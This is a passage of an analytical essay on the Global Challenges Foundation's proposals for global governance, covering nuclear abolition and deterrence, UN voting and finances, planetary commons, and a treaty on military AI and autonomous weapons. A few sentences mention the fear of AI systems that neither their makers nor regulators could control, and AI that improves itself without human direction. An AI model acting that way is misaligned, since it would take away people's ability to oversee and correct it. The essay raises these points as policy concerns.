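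The treaty text and revised regulations that Orback wanted were adopted, but without the enforcement he had asked for. Their adoption does not show that he or the foundation had any influence. Governments had decided in December 2021, a year before his article appeared, to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Similar caution applies to the rest of his list, most of which he took from Guterres and other authors.

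His last proposal was explicit legal protection for nuclear plants in wartime, along with more money for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were trying to prevent an accident in Ukraine. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already forbids attacks on nuclear power stations that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. But it makes an exception for a plant that gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Several major military powers, including the United States, have never ratified the protocol.

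A new treaty could remove the exception, but it might not have changed much in Ukraine. Russia had joined the 1977 protocol, and its soldiers still fought their way into the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022. More funding seems the better half of the proposal, because inspectors can report damage and unsafe conditions while the fighting continues. In the Pact's action on protecting civilians, governments made promises about essential civilian infrastructure but did not mention nuclear plants.

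### The advisory board and majority decisions

In May 2023 Rockström, Löfven and Orback (2023) endorsed a broader programme in *Global disasters demand global solutions*, urging Swedish readers to study and share the report of the High-Level Advisory Board, which Guterres had appointed. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, co-chaired the board, so the article partly promoted his own work. The three also criticised Sweden, arguing that it should neither put its own narrow interests first nor back international institutions without reforming them.

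Their article covers fossil fuels, development finance, a global commission on digital technology, Security Council reform and nuclear abolition. *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), by the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, gives the details. The board's co-chairs, who wanted to improve existing structures, write that their point of departure is "not one of disruption".

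The board's most general idea was to replace unanimity with qualified majorities on questions of global concern. For example, the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, has 65 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can stop a negotiation. Under a two-thirds rule, stopping one would take 22 members. The board blamed consensus for stagnation on nuclear disarmament and for letting a minority obstruct action on the environment, although it accepted that consensus can also protect weaker countries from the abuse of power.

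A majority vote cannot make the minority carry out the text it adopts. The National's *The next UN secretary general needs to restore the art of diplomacy* (2026) reported that the COP31 climate conference in Turkey ran into overtime in November 2026 and ended without a deal. A vote might have produced one, but climate finance was among the points in dispute, and a donor that loses a vote can keep its money. Lopez-Claros and colleagues included courts and an army in their plan because they saw this problem.

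The Pact became a small test of majority rule. Before the summit, the International Crisis Group warned that members might be unable to agree on even limited reforms. Gowan (2024) pointed to the Security Council's failure to respond meaningfully to the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan in *Will the Summit of the Future help the UN stop its rot?*. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment, and the summit opened "under a cloud of uncertainty", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

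According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's delegate, Sergey Vershinin, objected that governments had promised two years earlier to settle the text by consensus and had not done so. Delegations voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact. They could override Russia because the Pact is a political declaration that creates no new legal duties, whereas outvoting Russia on a binding obligation is much harder.

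The board proposed more Security Council seats for under-represented regions, limits on the veto, and a conference to review the Charter. It also proposed that threats the council failed to act on go straight to the General Assembly. The permanent members could not veto a decision to call a review conference, but they could still block whatever it agreed. In the Pact, governments agreed that the council should be larger and more representative, and promised further talks on the veto. They did not call a review conference or set a deadline, and the veto was still intact in December 2026.

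### Abolition and the case for deterrence

The board wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and suggested eliminating these weapons by 2045. Orback's joint article supports setting a date but does not name one. In the Pact, governments recommitted to the goal of total elimination but gave no date. They described the immediate goal as removing the danger of nuclear war.

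In his foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024), Orback recommends combining immediate, pragmatic steps with "blue-sky" thinking. His example is the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. He wants people to support the campaign behind it, more states to join the treaty, and states without nuclear weapons to take part in discussions on non-proliferation.

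They have a strong claim to be heard, since a nuclear winter would affect them too. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2020 report cites a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons lowers global temperatures by 8 degrees for four or five years, and concludes that most of the survivors would probably die of hunger.

But the ban also shows how little a voice can achieve alone. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, while all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by the end of 2025, none of them with nuclear weapons. The ban may strengthen the moral norm against nuclear weapons, but it does not bind the United States or Russia. New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026.

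Supporters of deterrence would say that abolition is the wrong goal, because the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945. Orback partly agrees. In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2022 foreword, he lists deterrence, treaties and cooperation among the safeguards that had "so far worked to reduce nuclear arsenals" and were now unravelling.

This credits deterrence with the wrong thing, since deterrence requires arsenals. Kennette Benedict, a nuclear specialist at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is more careful in the 2020 report. She credits the treaties with helping to cut the world's warheads from 68,000 in the late 1980s to about 14,000, and suggests that political restraint and a moral norm, as well as deterrence, may explain why nobody has used one. The norm helps explain cases that deterrence does not, such as America's decision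 not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons of its own.

The long peace is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the 77 years since then, the world would have had about a 46 percent chance of avoiding one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. The peace is only about twice as likely at the lower figure, so it only mildly favors that figure. It is, however, strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 percent a year, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war would then have been only 2 percent.

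The difference between those two lower figures could determine whether nuclear weapons save more lives than they take. Suppose that they prevent one conventional war as deadly as the Second World War, with 70 million deaths, every 50 years. That saves an average of 1.4 million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 800 million people, the weapons take more lives than they save, on average, once the probability of such a war exceeds about 0.18 percent a year. The assumption about prevented wars favors deterrence, because trade and democracy may also have prevented them. But the calculation also favors abolition, because countries that had given up their weapons would still know how to build them.

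Disarmament would also become harder as it progressed. A state that hid ten warheads would gain almost nothing while each side had thousands, but those ten could decide a war once everyone else had none. A date such as 2045 is credible only if inspectors could find a very small hidden stockpile, and the board calls for agreed verification without explaining how they would.

A promise of no first use is easier to reconcile with deterrence, because a state that makes it can still retaliate. It could reduce the danger that a government strikes early out of fear of an attack. Some American allies would object, since they rely on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion. Inspectors could not verify such a promise, but they could check how quickly missiles can be fired. Hundreds of weapons are ready for launch within minutes of an order. A country with submarines that would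 survive a first strike could take its land-based missiles off alert and still retaliate.

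## 2025–2026: defending international rules and limiting military AI

On 3 March 2025 President Donald Trump halted American military aid to Ukraine. That week Orback, by then the Global Challenges Foundation's strategic advisor, published an article in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet with Folke Tersman, a professor of philosophy at Uppsala University. The headline was "Unfortunately, NATO became what we warned about." Sweden had joined the alliance a year earlier. According to the foundation's summary, they wanted the EU to defend the rules-based world by cooperating more closely on defence, standing by its democratic values, and doing more for international law and the courts that uphold it. They also wanted Ukraine to join the EU sooner, according to FUF's *Week 10* (2025), a Swedish association's review of that week's opinion pages.

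Orback and Tersman's programme, which covered courts as well as armed forces, was more moderate than some other proposals in the same debate. Hagström (2025), in *The NATO Sweden joined no longer exists*, urged the government to look into ending its defence agreement with the United States. David Carlqvist, a security analyst, suggested that the Nordic countries form a nuclear weapons union.

International courts need help enforcing their decisions. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, received him the next year without arresting him. In April 2025 Hungary, an EU member, received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was also under a warrant from the court, and announced that it would leave the court. If the EU wants to support international courts, it could first press its own members to cooperate with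 them.

### Why the weak need rules

In his foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, Orback gave a more personal reason for defending rules. He wrote that they had protected him as the smallest in his class and the youngest of his siblings. He thinks rules also protect countries that reject the idea that "might is right", and may even give those countries a say in what the rules are.

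In one of his examples, one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a good reason to cut evenly and nobody has to supervise. But most classroom rules protect small children because a teacher enforces them, and there is no equivalent authority over countries. Hagström, a political scientist at the Swedish Defence University, recalls that realists call this condition anarchy, and suggests that the world may be returning to what was historically normal.

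Recent wars support the gloomier view. In *From Reform to Reinvention*, a report for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) points out that two permanent members of the Security Council have now attacked other countries without its authorisation: Russia attacked Ukraine, and the United States, alongside Israel, attacked Iran.

Rules can still help a weak country after a strong one has broken them. The UN Charter forbids conquest, so governments that wanted to help Ukraine in 2022 did not first have to agree on a principle. This added to the consequences Russia faced, though it did not prevent the invasion. But rules can also protect strong countries. For example, the countries that benefit from the UN veto helped to write it into the Charter.

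### Arming Europe without an arms race

In the same foreword, Orback warns against the temptation to "out-arm one's neighbour". Nine months earlier, he had called for closer European defence cooperation. The two positions are consistent if cooperation means spending the same money better. European armies operate many different types of tank and artillery, so buying jointly could give them more protection without a bigger budget. The positions are also consistent if Europe concentrates on equipment of little use for an invasion, such as air defences. Long-range missiles are harder to reconcile with his warning, because Russia would have to guess what they were for. But Russia was already fighting a war of conquest, and European restraint alone would hardly have stopped it.

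European defence is harder to reconcile with arms treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all EU members, gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which Orback also wants, could require the same countries to give up another weapon they may think they need. In his foreword, Orback does not explain what a government should do when the two aims conflict.

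### Who speaks for an ice sheet

Orback writes that the planetary commons, the shared natural systems on which all countries depend, "have a weak voice in our decision-making systems". He admits that he never used to think the Greenland Ice Sheet had anything to do with his future. He adds that no one can bargain with the ice sheet, because it responds to temperature and not to threats.

Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström explain the science and law behind this in the report's opening chapter. They write that human activity has breached seven of the nine planetary boundaries, the limits scientists have proposed for processes such as climate change, freshwater use and ocean acidification. Existing law on global commons mainly covers areas outside any country's borders, such as the high seas. Denton and Rockström want to extend the concept of global commons to every natural system that keeps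 the planet stable, wherever it lies.

If the Amazon rainforest, most of which lies in Brazil, is a planetary commons, other countries have a legitimate interest in what Brazilians do with their land. Brazil could reasonably ask to be paid for leaving the forest standing, a side payment like the one in the ten-state example. Greenland's ice, by contrast, melts mainly because of other countries' emissions, so the duties there would fall on the emitters, who have more reason to resist them.

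An ice sheet also needs people to speak for it, and somebody has to choose them. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. That worked within a single country and legal system. Among the foundation's partners, the Igarapé Institute is exploring a Global Climate and Nature Council, and a research centre of the United Nations University wants a UN commissioner for future generations. The council or the commissioner could present evidence to governments, but could not make them act on it unless governments granted that power.

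In the report's conclusion, the foundation's Eva Mineur, Anna Möller-Loswick and Anja Olin Pape cite asteroids as a danger that governments have prepared for better. In January 2025 astronomers calculated a 1.3 percent chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would strike Earth in 2032. Governments had already agreed on a threshold of 1 percent, so the UN's space office notified every member state, the first time an asteroid had met the criteria. Romana Kofler of that office describes how the estimate rose to 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February as more observations came in. Astronomers later put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Mineur and colleagues observe that no comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the AMOC, the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe mild, although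 they consider that risk far higher.

They are right about the lack of preparation, but asteroids are an easy case. Several centres calculate the probability from the same observations, and sending a warning costs almost nothing. Scientists disagree widely about the chance of an AMOC collapse, and acting on a warning would mean cutting emissions faster, so governments that disliked the response would dispute the estimate. Agreeing on the response in advance might still help, which is the idea behind the tail risk treaties that Rhodes and Kemp recommended.

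### From uncontrolled AI to military AI

The foundation has changed its mind several times about which dangers of AI to emphasise. Its 2015 report *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, included AI. They feared systems so intelligent that neither their makers nor an international regulator could control them, although they thought such systems might help solve most of the other problems. The 2020 report treated AI as an emerging risk, and in 2022 Orback mentioned it only in passing. In 2023 Rockström, Orback and their colleagues backed a global commission on digital technology and AI, an idea they took from the High-Level Advisory Board. AI was not among the three main risks in the 2024 report.

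The 2026 report includes AI as one of five risks, but only for its use in military decisions. Orback has the same focus in his foreword, where he names "the military use of artificial intelligence" and the arms race in autonomous weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation partnered with the podcast Global Dispatches on a series based on the report. The foundation's *Podcast series* page lists an episode on each of the other four risks but none on military AI.

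The narrower focus on military AI has practical advantages, since the laws of war already apply to any attack and governments have long experience with weapons treaties. But it leaves out the danger that worried Pamlin and Armstrong most, which could begin in a civilian company without any military involvement.

Governments have divided the subject in a similar way. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. Both deal only with non-military AI, so neither covers the weapons that concern Orback. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027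 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham's worry is closer to that of the 2015 report, and Orback's treaty, which would deal with machines that choose whom to attack, would do little about it.

### How AI could make a war more likely

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the report's chapter on military AI and the overview that precedes it. The foundation notes that the views in the report are not necessarily those of the foundation. Garcia writes mostly about decision support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Major military powers already use these systems. Supporters hope they will make attacks more accurate and reduce casualties.

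Garcia fears that once rival armies all have such software, each will be under pressure to decide as fast as its opponents and will have less time to check what the software recommends. Commanders may come to rely on recommendations whose basis they cannot inspect. Even if it tested well, the software can also fail in situations unlike those in its training data, or when an enemy feeds it false information. Two armies could therefore misread each other and escalate before anyone understood what had happened. Afterwards it might be unclear who was responsible, although the laws of war assume that a person is.

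Garcia considers nuclear command the gravest case. If a warning system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is 0.1 percent a year, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every true one. An officer who sees an alarm from such a system should therefore be almost certain that it is false, and time to check is the most valuable thing anyone can give that officer. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed only five.

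AI could also help, since a system that combined more sensors might raise fewer false alarms, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. The outcome depends on whether governments use the time they gain to check the information or to act sooner. Garcia expects competition to push them to act sooner. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it would be stronger with evidence comparing how often the software and human staff mislead commanders.

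Garcia recommends permanent international institutions and regular talks, involving both companies and governments, where armies would share what they had learned from high-stakes uses of AI and agree on confidence-building measures. Developers would consider ethics and law from the earliest stage of design, which Garcia calls "responsibility by design". Garcia is a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which published a report called *Responsible by Design* in 2025, so Garcia is partly recommending the commission's own work. The proposed framework also includes transparency, legal accountability and technical safeguards. These are sensible aims, but Garcia says that armies keep their AI capabilities secret, and the framework gives them little reason to disclose them.

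Smaller steps may be easier. Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends hotlines and advance notifications in the chapter on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify that the other is keeping that promise, but it addresses Garcia's most serious case and needed only two governments.

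### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Orback writes that a "meaningful, legally binding instrument" on the development and use of autonomous weapons "feels as urgent as it is complex and difficult". He doesn't specify what it should forbid. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It also proposed limits on the rest, such as restrictions on where and for how long they may operate.

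Such a treaty might do little about the software that Garcia describes. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision, whereas a decision support system leaves the decision to an officer, at least formally. An officer who approves a hundred recommended targets in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. A treaty that only required a human decision would permit this. To prevent it, the treaty would also have to specify how much time and information the officer must have.

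Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017. All the major military powers take part, and decisions require consensus. In the 2026 report, Garcia describes disputes over definitions and says it remains unresolved what counts as meaningful human control and how the laws of war apply to decision support. Drones show why the definitions are difficult. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that lets the drone continue to a target the pilot has already chosen. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on how much the software may decide after the link is lost. The Geneva group's task was to work out elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026. If it succeeded, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty based on those elements.

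Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough. They have that majority, since 164 states voted for a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 165 for one on military AI in 2024, with two against. But these resolutions are not binding, and a government gives up very little by voting for one. The same is true of the declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed and which has no penalties. Garcia warns that a treaty from the General Assembly might fail to win over the major military powers.

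Those powers might well stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did when other governments banned anti-personnel mines. Supporters of a treaty reply that a ban can stigmatize a weapon even in countries that don't join, and the United States did largely stop using such mines for many years. But in 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine, and the five European withdrawals came soon after, so the stigma seems to have weakened just when armies most wanted the weapon.

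Verification is harder for autonomous weapons than for mines or chemicals. Inspectors can count shells, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may no longer need it after a software update, so states would have little evidence that others were complying. Supporters can point to the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which works without inspections. Governments adopted it under the same convention as the Geneva talks, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. However, blinding lasers offered armies only a modest advantage, while a drone that still works under jamming can decide a battle. A treaty could require armies to keep records of what their weapons did, which would help investigators after a suspected violation if the army handed over genuine records.

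Another objection is easier to answer: private companies develop most military AI, often from civilian products, and they are not parties to treaties. Members of the chemical weapons ban must pass national laws that bind their companies, and must let inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Armed forces are also the main customers for weapons, so a company has less reason to develop one that they have agreed not to buy. Wan would also include companies in the discussions, citing SpaceX's role in the war in Ukraine. A treaty would not stop an armed group from putting freely available software on a civilian drone, but it could keep the most capable weapons out of most arsenals.

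### Whether the UN needs repair or redesign

Ryan doubts that the UN as it stands can handle problems of this kind. Ryan distinguishes reform, which would make the organisation more efficient, from "reinvention", which would change who has authority in it, what incentives governments face and who pays. UN80, the savings programme that Guterres started for the UN's eightieth anniversary, is reform in this sense. Ryan calls it necessary but insufficient, and complains that budget cuts have overtaken it.

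The UN's finances are Ryan's best evidence. Members owed a record 1.57 billion dollars in regular dues at the end of 2025. By early February 2026 the United States alone owed 2.19 billion, nearly three times its share of that year's budget (22 percent of 3.45 billion). Guterres warned in January that the money could run out by July. The shortage is made worse by a UN rule that requires the organisation to credit members with unspent contributions even when it never received them. A country that supplies more than a fifth of the budget can therefore obstruct almost anything the UN does without a veto, by not paying its dues.

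Ryan is less convincing on how to change this. Ryan writes that reinvention "does not require a new Charter" but includes structural reform of the veto. The permanent members could promise to use the veto less, but they can block any formal limit. Ryan also notes that China has strong reasons to resist any design that makes states less central, which is also a problem for Orback's multistakeholder model. Mineur and colleagues write that the foundation still supports efforts to reform the Charter through the Global Governance Forum and a coalition named after Article 109, the clause that provides for a review conference.

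States could agree on a weapons treaty without waiting for any of this, because its members could fund a separate organisation, as the members of the chemical weapons ban do, and keep it out of the UN's budget crisis. But if the richest military powers stayed out, the members would have to cover the full cost of inspecting one another, and the largest arsenals would go uninspected.
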